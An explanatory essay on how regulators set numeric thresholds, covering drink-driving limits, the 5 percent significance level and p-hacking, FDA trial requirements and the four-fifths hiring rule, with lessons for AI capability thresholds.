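# How regulators choose numeric thresholds, and what their record shows about dangerous capability thresholds for AI

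## What a numeric threshold is and how one can be chosen

A numeric threshold is a rule whose consequences depend on whether a measured quantity is above or below a fixed number. Regulators use such rules in nearly every field. US law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping duties and limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. The European Union applies extra scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives these examples and points out a shared weakness, which is that thresholds set a discrete boundary while most risks vary continuously. A toy with 101 parts per million of lead is hardly worse for a child than one with 99, but only the first is illegal.

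AI companies and governments have only a few years' experience writing thresholds for AI models that might help someone build a weapon or automate AI research. Drug regulators, labour inspectors and statisticians have worked with fixed numbers for decades, long enough to leave a record of where the numbers came from and how people behaved near them.

### The parts of a threshold

A threshold has four parts: a quantity, a number to compare it with, a consequence, and a party who does the measuring. For the drink-driving limit in England and Wales, the quantity is the concentration of alcohol in a driver's body. The Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026) gives the number as 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, or 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath. The consequence is a criminal charge, which can bring up to six months in prison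 and an unlimited fine, according to the motoring magazine Autocar. The police do the measuring. The forensic paper *Development of a Gas-Tight Syringe Headspace GC-FID Method* explains that most prosecutions rest on a breath reading, and that blood or urine is analysed when the driver cannot give a breath sample.

People argue mostly about the number, but the other parts of a threshold matter as much. Scotland cut its drink-drive limit from 80 milligrams to 50 in 2014, and casualties did not fall significantly. *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders*, by the economists James and Francesconi, emphasizes enforcement in discussing why. A lower limit probably has little effect on drivers who don't expect to be tested.

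Blood alcohol is a proxy for bad driving, meaning that regulators measure it because they cannot measure the real concern directly. Breath alcohol is in turn a proxy for blood alcohol. Blood alcohol is a fairly good proxy. A review cited by the Department for Transport found that, compared with sober drivers, the risk of dying in a crash is at least 3 times as high for drivers with 20 to 50 milligrams, at least 6 times as high between 50 and 80, and 11 times as high between 80 and 100. But the same review found that younger drivers are at particular risk whatever their reading, so the same number represents different amounts of danger in different people.

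The risk also rises gradually through 80 milligrams. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits*, a study of the Scottish change, cites an estimate that the odds of fatal injury multiply by 1.74 for every additional 20 milligrams. On that estimate, a driver at 81 milligrams has odds about 6 percent higher than a driver at 79, but only the driver at 81 is committing a crime.

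### Rules, standards and triggers

Older drink-driving laws forbade driving "under the influence" or "while impaired" without setting a numeric limit. A chapter on alcohol from Science Serving Society describes how arrests depended largely on a police officer's judgement and trials on vague definitions. Instruments that could measure alcohol objectively made numeric limits possible, and Norway enacted the first in 1936, at 50 milligrams.

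Lawyers call the older kind of law a standard and the newer kind a rule, or a bright-line rule where the cutoff is sharp and simple. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes them by whether the law's content is decided before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as when a court or an official decides whether what somebody did was reasonable. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey must guess how an official will later decide, and the official must then decide. A law is created once, but the costs of using it recur with every case, which favours rules for conduct that happens often. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law's content when they can cheaply find out beforehand how it applies to them.

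But a simple rule also prohibits some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct. For example, an experienced driver at 85 milligrams may well be safer than a nervous eighteen-year-old at 75.

Thresholds also differ in what happens when they are crossed. Crossing a hard limit, such as the 80-milligram figure, is itself a violation or, in other fields, grounds for refusing an approval. A trigger starts further scrutiny or duties but forbids nothing by itself. British drink-driving law also has a trigger, set at 200 milligrams, or 2.5 times the limit. A driver who reaches it becomes a "high risk offender" and, when the driving ban ends, must satisfy the licensing agency that they no longer pose a risk before getting the licence back.

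### Choosing the number when the costs are known

Suppose a regulator could assign a loss to each kind of mistake. Let C_FP be the loss from a false alarm (a "false positive", acting against something harmless) and C_FN the loss from a miss (a "false negative", letting something dangerous through). Let p be the probability of danger given the measurement, and assume correct decisions carry no loss.

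Acting is a mistake only if there was no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back is a mistake only if there was danger, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to pick whichever option has the lower expected cost. Here that means acting when p × C_FN is at least (1 − p) × C_FP, and rearranging gives:

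p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 99. The cutoff is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent, where acting and holding back both have an expected loss of 0.99. At a probability of 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.98 from acting and 1.98 from holding back, so the regulator should act, even though the alarm will be false 49 times out of 50. At half a percent, the expected loss is 0.995 from acting and 0.495 from holding back, so the regulator should hold back.

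Only the ratio of the costs matters, and the cutoff moves with it:

| Cost of a miss, as a multiple of the cost of a false alarm | Act when the probability of danger is at least |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The first row is the worked example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for making predicted probabilities trustworthy.

The formula also explains why triggers usually belong lower than hard limits. A false alarm at a trigger leads to an unnecessary inspection, which does less harm than an unnecessary ban, so C_FP is smaller and the cutoff is lower. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two cutoffs for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cutoff, treat at once above the higher one, and order a test in between.

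The formula gives a probability, but an inspector has a reading, so setting a usable limit requires someone to work out the probability of harm at each reading. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that for a single fixed cutoff, the estimate has to be right only at the cutoff. Elsewhere, it only has to rank cases correctly by risk. But if the consequences of errors change and the cutoff moves from 1 percent to 10 percent, the regulator has to know which reading corresponds to 10 percent. A regulator who expects to revise the cutoff therefore needs accurate estimates across the whole range of readings.

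The curve also shifts with how common the danger is. A reading might appear ten times as often in dangerous cases as in safe ones. If one case in 100 is dangerous, that reading implies about a 9 percent probability of danger, but if one in 10,000 is, the probability is only about 0.1 percent. With a 1 percent cutoff, a regulator would act on the reading in the first setting but not in the second.

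### Choosing it when they are not

Regulators have to set a threshold even though few of them can supply the values the formula needs. A miss may be a disaster that has never happened, and the people whom false alarms would burden rarely agree with the people they might endanger about how bad such a disaster would be.

Regulators often follow convention. Countries that adopted alcohol limits generally began with 50, 80 or 100 milligrams, though no feature of the risk curve singles out those values. James and Francesconi note that the government's plan for a lower limit in England and Wales would bring it into line with Scotland and most of Europe, a reason that also rests on limits chosen elsewhere. Compromise can lead to a conventional number too. *Responses needed* (2026), from the charity Alcohol Change UK, calls for 20 milligrams, and the current limit is 80. Bargaining tends to produce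 a figure like 50, whether or not that best balances the harms of too strict a limit against those of too lax a one.

The charity based its own figure of 20 milligrams partly on what instruments can detect. It describes this limit as essentially zero tolerance, with an allowance for low but traceable amounts of alcohol, which would be an offence under a limit of zero.

A regulator can also base a threshold on what the industry can achieve. It may set the limit at the level the industry could reach with known technology at a reasonable cost. Or it may set the limit around what most of the industry already does, so that the rule constrains only the companies that lag behind, or for now nobody. Both kinds of threshold reflect the state of an industry at one moment, and they become outdated when the technology changes.

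A number picked in any of these ways still implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, if it can be read as a probability. A 10 percent cutoff makes sense only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody discussed that ratio when choosing it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute convened, reports that participants saw thresholds as full of value judgements and worried that expressing them as probabilities could conceal this.

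### The incentive at the line

When a risk rises smoothly but a rule takes effect suddenly at a threshold, firms benefit from staying just below it. If a rule imposes a heavy duty on firms at 100 units of something, a firm at 101 can escape the whole duty by shedding two units. A firm at 150 would have to shed a third of what it has, and will probably accept the duty. Firms slightly above the threshold therefore move to slightly below it. This causes clustering, with too many firms just below the threshold and a matching shortage just above it. Economists can estimate the size of this effect by comparing the actual distribution with the smooth one they would expect without the threshold.

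Clustering near a threshold can have innocent causes, such as rounding. It is strategic when people change their conduct, or their reports of it, to avoid the consequence that the threshold triggers. To do this, they need to know their own measured value fairly exactly and be able to adjust it, and avoiding the consequence has to be worth the trouble.

Whether strategic clustering does harm depends largely on how closely the proxy is related to the danger. A toymaker who takes lead out of paint to get under 100 parts per million has made a safer toy. When the two are only loosely related, people can lower the measured value without reducing the danger.

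### Terms for AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold in this field as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity of interest with a value and subjects those who surpass it to more regulatory scrutiny. Most AI laws so far use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), with thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26. Compute is a proxy for capability. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable, but that better algorithms may produce high-risk systems with less.

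A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or government calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. In Kaplow's terms, that wording is close to a standard, since the people who judge a particular model must decide what counts as clear. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. For example, US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct kind but the hardest to apply to AI, which lacks aviation's long record of failures. It finds that capability thresholds are the most common kind in company policies.

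Developers check a model against a capability threshold with evaluations, which are tests of what it can do or tends to do. Some evaluations measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. Weak elicitation understates that ability, so it matters who runs the tests. Timing matters too, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, but gets evaluation results only once there is a model to test, and learns the effect on the public only after release. They also warn against letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, and cite an earlier AI policy in New York that resulted in widespread "null compliance".

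### Three questions

One can judge how a threshold has worked by asking where its number came from, whether the people or companies it applies to have clustered just on the permitted side of it, and what prompted any revisions.

Britain set its drink-driving limit at 80 milligrams in 1967, one of the three values that countries commonly started from. Drivers have reason to stay just under the limit, but hardly anyone can control their blood alcohol to within a few milligrams over an evening, so they have little scope to cluster there deliberately. England and Wales have not revised the limit in 59 years. The Department for Transport cites estimates that a lower limit could prevent between 25 and 100 deaths a year, and its consultation asked the public whether to adopt one. The government was still preparing its response in late November 2026, according to Road Safety GB's *RAC urges Government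 to introduce alcolocks for repeat drink-drive offenders*.

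## The 5 percent significance level

Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics usually call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* cites a text-mining study that counted about nine p-values per article in 385,393 biomedical papers. Drug regulators and journal editors rely on the 0.05 threshold, though no legislature enacted it. Unlike drivers, whose breath the police test, researchers generally calculate their own p-values, often after months of work that will be hard to publish if the p-value is 0.06.

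### What a p-value measures

To calculate a p-value, a researcher starts by assuming that there is no real effect (the "null hypothesis"). The p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to see whether it is biased. A fair coin gives a split of 60–40 or wider in about 5.7 percent of such experiments, so 60 heads means p = 0.057. With 61 heads, p falls to 0.035, and the result becomes significant at the 5 percent level.

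The significance level is the cutoff for calling a result significant, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the data. It sets the long-run rate of false alarms among tests of effects that don't exist. At a level of 0.05, about one such test in 20 comes out significant by chance.

The chance that a significant result is false can be much higher than 5 percent. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 80 percent power, meaning that they detect a real effect 80 percent of the time, so they find 80 of the 100 real effects. They also get false alarms on 5 percent of the other 900 hypotheses, which makes 45. Of the 125 significant results, 36 percent are false. Many people believe the figure is only 5 percent, a mistake that Cohen (1994) discusses in *The earth is round (p < .05)* and that another psychologist had named "the permanent illusion".

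A stricter level reduces false positives, but to keep 80 percent power at 0.005, researchers need about 70 percent more participants than at 0.05. If they can't recruit them, power falls to about 50 percent, and they miss about half of the real effects.

| Level and sample size | Real effects found | False alarms | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
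| 0.005, with 70% more participants | 80 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 0.005, with the same participants | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |

The result also depends on how many of the hypotheses were true, just as the meaning of an inspector's reading depends on how common the danger is. If half of the 1,000 were true, only about 6 percent of the significant results at 0.05 would be false.

### Where 1 in 20 came from

Nineteenth-century scientists described the scatter in their measurements with the "probable error", the distance from the average within which half of the measurements fall. *On the Origins of the .05 Level of Statistical Significance* (Cowles and Davis, 1982) found that by the early 1900s many researchers treated a difference of three probable errors as real. On a bell curve, that is 2.02 standard deviations, or a p-value of about 0.043.

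In his 1925 handbook for researchers, as *Null hypothesis significance testing* quotes it, the British statistician Ronald Fisher noted that p = 0.05 falls at 1.96 standard deviations, "or nearly 2", and that "it is convenient to take this point as a limit". A year later he wrote that anyone who wanted a stricter threshold could use 1 in 50 or 1 in 100, but that he preferred 5 percent. In 1929 he called the level "arbitrary, but convenient". US courts later adopted a similar benchmark of two or three standard deviations for hiring statistics.

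*Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI* points out that the economist Francis Edgeworth had proposed a much stricter test in 1885, with a cutoff that works out at about 0.005. Fisher's 5 percent level may have become the convention partly because of how he printed his tables. *Statistical significance*, an article for radiologists, says that Fisher shortened the long tables of his rival Karl Pearson, probably for copyright reasons as well as to save space, and so gave prominence to a few selected levels. Before computers, researchers looked up their p-values in such tables and could report only that a result had passed one of the printed levels.

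According to *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), Fisher was lenient because he thought a false alarm would do little harm. He expected other researchers to soon try to repeat a promising result and drop it if they failed, whereas a missed improvement in crop yields might stay undiscovered. He therefore used 0.05 to decide which results deserved another experiment, and considered a fact established only when a well-designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach that level.

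That is a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, which the formula in the previous section requires, and it suits agricultural research in the 1920s. Other fields adopted the 5 percent level without making that judgement. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* recounts that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who introduced the idea of balancing false alarms against misses, never recommended a fixed level and held that the choice "must be left to the investigator". Cohen later made 80 percent power a convention too, accepting a 20 percent risk of a miss against a 5 percent risk of a false alarm because he considered a false alarm roughly four times as serious. Fisher had thought false alarms the less serious error, so researchers who plan a study with both conventional numbers are combining opposite views of which error is worse.

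### Fields that set their own levels

Geneticists needed a stricter level because they run so many tests. A genome-wide association study checks variants across the whole genome for links to a disease. With a million independent tests and no real links, a level of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives 5 × 10^-8, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms in the study at about 5 percent. Pe'er and colleagues (2008), in *Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies of nearly all common variants*, estimated that European populations have about a million independent variants and African populations about twice as many. Geneticists therefore have an empirical basis for dividing by a million, but they inherited the 0.05 level.

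Particle physicists customarily claim a discovery only at "five sigma", or five standard deviations. If there were nothing to discover, chance would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) gives reasons for this strict threshold. Many three- and four-sigma effects had disappeared with more data. Physicists also search wide ranges of energy, which makes a chance excess somewhere more likely, and they worry that their instruments have flaws they haven't accounted for.

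Lyons nevertheless doubts that one level suits every search. He suggests about three sigma for a process that established theory predicts and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. A team in Italy had reported such neutrinos in 2011 at about six sigma, but the result was caused by a badly connected fibre-optic cable. The p-value did not reflect this fault because a p-value accounts only for errors that the statistical model includes.

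### Clustering just below 0.05

Unlike drivers, researchers can watch their p-value change as they work, and they have many ways to change it. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives the example of a team that tests four measures of the same mental ability, none of them related to the outcome, and has an 18.5 percent chance that at least one comes out significant. The team can raise its chances further by dropping outliers, combining measures, or analyzing men and women separately. *Big little lies*, a compendium of these strategies, defines "p-hacking" as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one.

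*Examining publication bias* distinguishes p-hacking from the "file drawer", in which authors or editors leave non-significant studies unpublished. The file drawer alone would make published results look suspicious, because it removes results above 0.05, but it doesn't add any below. P-hacking moves results from above 0.05 to below it, which creates both a shortage above and an excess below.

Masicampo and Lalande (2012), in *A peculiar prevalence of p values just below .05*, collected 3,627 p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 from three leading psychology journals. They fitted a smooth curve to the whole range and found more values between 0.045 and 0.05 than the curve predicted. The psychologist Daniël Lakens objected in *What p-hacking really looks like* (2015) that unpublished results alone could explain this excess. If journals reject many results above 0.05, the number of published p-values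 drops sharply at that point. A smooth curve fitted across the drop will run too low just before it, so the number of values there will look excessive even if no researcher adjusted an analysis to get below 0.05.

*Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in psychology* (Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) then examined 258,050 test results from eight psychology journals. Three of the journals had a bump just below 0.05, but it disappeared when the researchers recalculated the p-values from the underlying statistics in the articles. Authors in all eight journals had also incorrectly rounded p-values down. At least some of the clustering in psychology therefore seems to come from how authors reported their results rather than from their analyses.

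The evidence from economics is stronger. Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016), in *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back*, gathered about 50,000 tests from three top economics journals. After allowing for the journals' preference for strong results, they still found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. They estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the tests that narrowly passed did so because researchers had picked a favourable specification. This answers Lakens's objection fairly well, although the size of the estimate depends on the distribution of results before any selection, which nobody can observe.

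The evidence is less clear across science as a whole. Head and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, text-mined p-values from many disciplines and concluded that p-hacking was widespread but had little effect on the average effect sizes that researchers get by pooling studies. Botella and Suero (2020) noticed that the p-value distributions were strikingly similar in very distant disciplines, which is odd because their shape should vary with the size of the effects in each field.

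Clinical trials offer a useful comparison, since far more money depends on them but researchers have less freedom. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) analysed more than 12,000 p-values for the main outcomes of trials on the US government's public registry. The trials were phase II, which are typically smaller and give early evidence of whether a drug works, and phase III, which companies use to seek approval. They found no bunching on the significant side of the 5 percent line overall, but they did find a jump there for phase III trials by small companies.

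Phase III trials also had a larger share of significant results than phase II trials. Manipulation could produce this difference, but so could companies' tendency to abandon drugs that do badly in phase II, which leaves more promising drugs for phase III. After accounting for this tendency, Adda and colleagues could explain almost all of the extra significant results for large companies, but only some of them for small ones. A small company may depend on a single drug, so it has more to lose from a p-value of 0.06, just above the 0.05 threshold.

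### Preregistration

The registry probably helps explain the missing bunching. Sponsors of most drug trials in the US have to register them and name the main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to switch to whichever outcome worked. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials from before 2000 and in 2 of the 25 later ones, after registration had become standard. Other things changed over those decades, including the quality of the standard care that new treatments had to beat, so the drop can't all be attributed to registration.

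Academic researchers have voluntarily adopted the same idea under the name preregistration, with mixed results. In 2024, Brodeur and colleagues examined 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments and found no meaningful difference between preregistered studies and the rest, though studies that had also filed a complete analysis plan showed less p-hacking. A registration that names a hypothesis but leaves the analysis open still lets researchers search for a significant result. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* warns that the badges some journals award for preregistration may themselves become a target, as p-values did.

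A more demanding version is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96 percent of ordinary psychology articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of registered reports. Authors may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but the gap is very large. The format also means that neither authors nor editors gain anything from a p-value below 0.05.

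### Two trials for a new drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug only if there is "substantial evidence" that it works. For decades the agency generally took this to require two adequate and well-controlled trials, each normally significant at the 0.05 level. That level is two-sided, so the 5 percent is split evenly between apparent benefit and apparent harm. A useless drug therefore has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance (0.025 × 0.025) of appearing beneficial in two independent trials.

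This figure applies only if the company runs exactly two trials. If it ran three and needed any two to succeed, a useless drug's chance of passing would rise to about 1 in 540. Requiring two successes also makes a good drug more likely to fail. A drug with a 90 percent chance of succeeding in each trial has only an 81 percent chance of succeeding in both.

Congress loosened the requirement in 1997 by allowing one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on how the drug works in the body. Single-trial approvals became common well before the official default changed. According to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the US market in 2020 had a single pivotal trial (the kind that approval rests on). *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of studies behind an approval was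 one.

In September 2025 the FDA announced a process for very rare genetic diseases that relies on one trial with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 two of its leaders extended the idea to drugs in general in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They accepted that a second trial cuts false positives among inert substances from 250 to 6 in 10,000, but argued that companies now rarely test inert substances, because laboratory work has usually shown how a drug acts before a large trial begins.

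How much this matters depends on the share of drugs entering pivotal trials that really work. With 90 percent power per trial, and leaving aside all other evidence, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Share of tested drugs that work | Successful drugs that are useless, one trial | Successful drugs that are useless, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

If Prasad and Makary are right about modern drug development, the first row is closer to the truth and the loss of protection is modest. Their case is weaker for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where biologists understand the cause poorly and most candidate drugs have failed. They partly allow for this, saying the agency may still require a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or a trial has flaws.

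They also argue that a second trial doesn't help if both share a bad design, such as an outdated comparison treatment. That is true, but a second trial run by different people in different hospitals does guard against errors peculiar to the first, which a very low p-value in one trial can't do, as the physicists with the loose cable found. Separately, former FDA officials told Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that they were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

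The FDA followed up in June 2026 with revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. It keeps the 5 percent level as the common choice, expressed as a one-sided 0.025, but the agency may expect a stricter level when earlier evidence for the drug is weak and may accept a looser one for some serious or rare diseases. Companies must agree on the level in advance. The FDA also tells them to consider what would follow from a false positive and from a false negative, which is close to the weighing of consequences that regulators often skip.

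The draft is less precise about when one trial is enough. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that a company will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence. The draft gives no number for either phrase, so in Kaplow's terms the agency has replaced part of a rule with a standard. Europe's medicines regulator has accepted single trials since 2001, but it asks for statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. In September 2026 the European regulator's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". By December Prasad and Makary had left the posts they held when they announced the policy, and the guidance was still a draft.

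In January 2026 the FDA also published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which offer an alternative to p-values. It had promised the industry this guidance in an agreement on user fees. A Bayesian analysis begins with a probability distribution for the drug's effect, often based on earlier trials, and updates it with the new data. The result is a probability that the drug works, which many people wrongly believe a p-value gives. But somebody still has to decide how high that probability must be. In simple cases with no prior information, requiring 97.5 percent leads to the same decision as a one-sided significance level of 0.025.

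### Attempts to change the number

In 2018, Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed in *Redefine statistical significance* that scientists use a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". They argued that a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence, favouring a real effect over none by about 3 to 1 on reasonable assumptions. They also cited attempts to repeat published psychology experiments, in which 49 percent of the original results below 0.005 were replicated, compared with 24 percent of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

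Lakens and 87 colleagues replied the same year in *Justify Your Alpha*. They saw no good reason to replace one universal number with another, and they feared that larger studies would leave less money for repeating earlier ones. They wanted researchers to choose a level for each study and defend it in advance, much as Neyman and Pearson had intended. This takes better account of the consequences of error, since a cheap screening experiment and a test of a dangerous drug shouldn't share a cutoff. But readers and editors would have to judge a separate argument for every study, which is much more work, and 0.05 has survived largely because it avoids that work.

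The American Statistical Association had avoided proposing any number. Its 2016 statement advised against basing scientific conclusions or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Three years later, an editorial in one of its journals urged researchers to stop saying "statistically significant". Stang and Rothman (2024), in *Authors' Reply*, acknowledge that this was not the association's official position. Trkulja and Hrabač (2019), in *Further thoughts on P*, stressed that neither document asked anyone to abandon p-values. In 2021, a task force appointed by the association's president defended significance tests as useful when researchers apply them properly.

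Few journals have made drastic changes. *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values in 2015, and a later review of its articles found researchers claiming more than their data supported. In 2019, the *New England Journal of Medicine* began restricting p-values to analyses for which researchers had planned a correction for multiple tests, and asking for confidence intervals elsewhere. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible effect sizes, and regulators already use one to judge generic drugs. Neugut and Fojo (2024), in *The statistical significance revolution*, want oncologists to rely more on confidence intervals, though they grant that 0.05 "has generally functioned well". But a 95 percent interval normally excludes zero exactly when p is below 0.05, so a reader who checks only whether the interval includes zero is still applying the 0.05 threshold.

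Psychology studies have improved, while the significance cutoff has stayed at 0.05. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined about 240,000 psychology papers from 2004 to 2024. The share of significant p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 fell from about 32 percent to 26 percent, which is roughly the share expected from studies of real effects with 80 percent power. Psychologists had started using larger samples.

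## The four-fifths ratio in hiring

In the 1970s, US agencies wanted a quick way to spot hiring practices that screened out people of one race or sex. They chose a simple ratio, 80 percent, over a significance test, partly because most employers hire so few people. An employer with twelve vacancies can't hire more people to get a more reliable result, the way a psychologist can recruit more participants.

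After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed job discrimination, many employers kept using written tests that minority applicants failed at higher rates, often without evidence that the tests predicted good work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that a practice with this effect is illegal unless business necessity justifies it, even if the employer never meant to discriminate. This doctrine is called disparate impact. *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), a notice from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies, recounts this history and introduced their rule for deciding how large a difference deserves attention.

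### How the rule works

An investigator calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number of people hired from the group by the number who applied. The investigator then divides each rate by the highest one. Under the EEOC's regulations, federal agencies generally regard a result below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact", but not a result above it.

The agencies worked through an example in *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). An employer hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. The other three rates are 85, 80 and 75 percent of the white rate, so only the American Indian rate, which is below four-fifths, indicates adverse impact.

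An employer whose ratio is below four-fifths must either change the hiring procedure or "validate" it, which means showing that it predicts or measures job performance. An employer above four-fifths usually needs no evidence that its procedure works. When asked whether the rule tolerated up to 20 percent discrimination, the agencies said it didn't, because the ratio gave them only a basis for an initial inference.

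They also wrote exceptions into the rule. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

### Where the 80 percent came from

The 80 percent threshold came from California, where a technical panel began advising the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971 and the commission published guidelines containing the test in 1972. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) found no earlier mention of the rule and no official explanation of the figure, but it did find an anecdote about the panel in a 2006 handbook by Dan Biddle. In that account, some members wanted 70 percent and others wanted 90, so the panel split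 the difference. Members also wanted a significance test, but they knew that the commission's field staff could not realistically run one. They therefore used the 80 percent test as a first screen, and an employer that passed it would face no significance test.

This story is plausible, since 80 is exactly halfway between the numbers the two camps proposed. But it comes from a single account published 34 years after the event, and no document from the time confirms it.

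Federal officials who oversaw government contractors adopted the ratio in a 1974 memo, again as a trigger for closer scrutiny. By 1978 the EEOC was handling up to 80,000 investigations a year, according to an interview with its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, that Watkins and Chen cite. The agency needed a way to decide which cases to pursue.

Some employers and professionals asked the EEOC and its partner agencies to use statistical significance instead, while some civil rights groups objected that a four-fifths ratio would allow unlawful discrimination. The agencies rejected both positions. They argued that the great majority of employers don't hire enough people for most jobs for statistical significance to be the main test. A year later they added that in a small sample, even a large real difference will probably not be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. These are good reasons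 to use a ratio, but they don't favor 80 percent over 70 or 90.

### Three failures of arithmetic

The ratio is unreliable when few people apply. Suppose an employer hires four of five men and three of five women. The ratio is 0.75, which is below four-fifths, but hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. The EEOC and its partner agencies anticipated this problem. In their example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants, also a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more black applicant in place of a white one, the black hiring rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies said they would not normally act on numbers that a single hire could reverse.

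The problem extends well beyond tiny employers. Suppose an employer is perfectly even-handed, so that every applicant from two equally large groups has the same chance of getting a job. Luck alone will often push one group's rate below four-fifths of the other's:

| Applicants in each group | Each applicant's chance of a job | Chance that one group falls below four-fifths of the other |
|---|---|---|
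| 10 | 50% | 56% |
| 100 | 50% | 11% |
| 100 | 10% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

False alarms depend more on the number hired than on the number who apply, so a selective employer can have 200 applicants and still get a ratio that is mostly noise. The rule also misses real disparities. If the true chances of being hired are 50 percent for one group and 35 percent for the other, and each group has 100 applicants, the ratio will be 0.8 or higher about 22 percent of the time.

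When there are many applicants, a difference in hiring rates can pass the four-fifths test even though it is almost certainly real. An employer that hires 500 of 1,000 men and 405 of 1,000 women has a ratio of 0.81. If men and women had the same chance of being hired, a gap at least that wide would appear in about one in 50,000 such rounds of hiring.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or rejections. Suppose 99 percent of one group pass a test and 96 percent of another. The ratio of pass rates is 0.97, but members of the second group fail four times as often. Their failure rate would have to exceed 20 percent, more than 20 times that of the first group, before the rule indicated adverse impact. The agencies gave the example of a ban on hiring anyone with an arrest record, which they supposed would exclude 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of other white people.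 They said they would find adverse impact even though the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, because the ban excluded Hispanic people two and a half times as often and the national sample was large.

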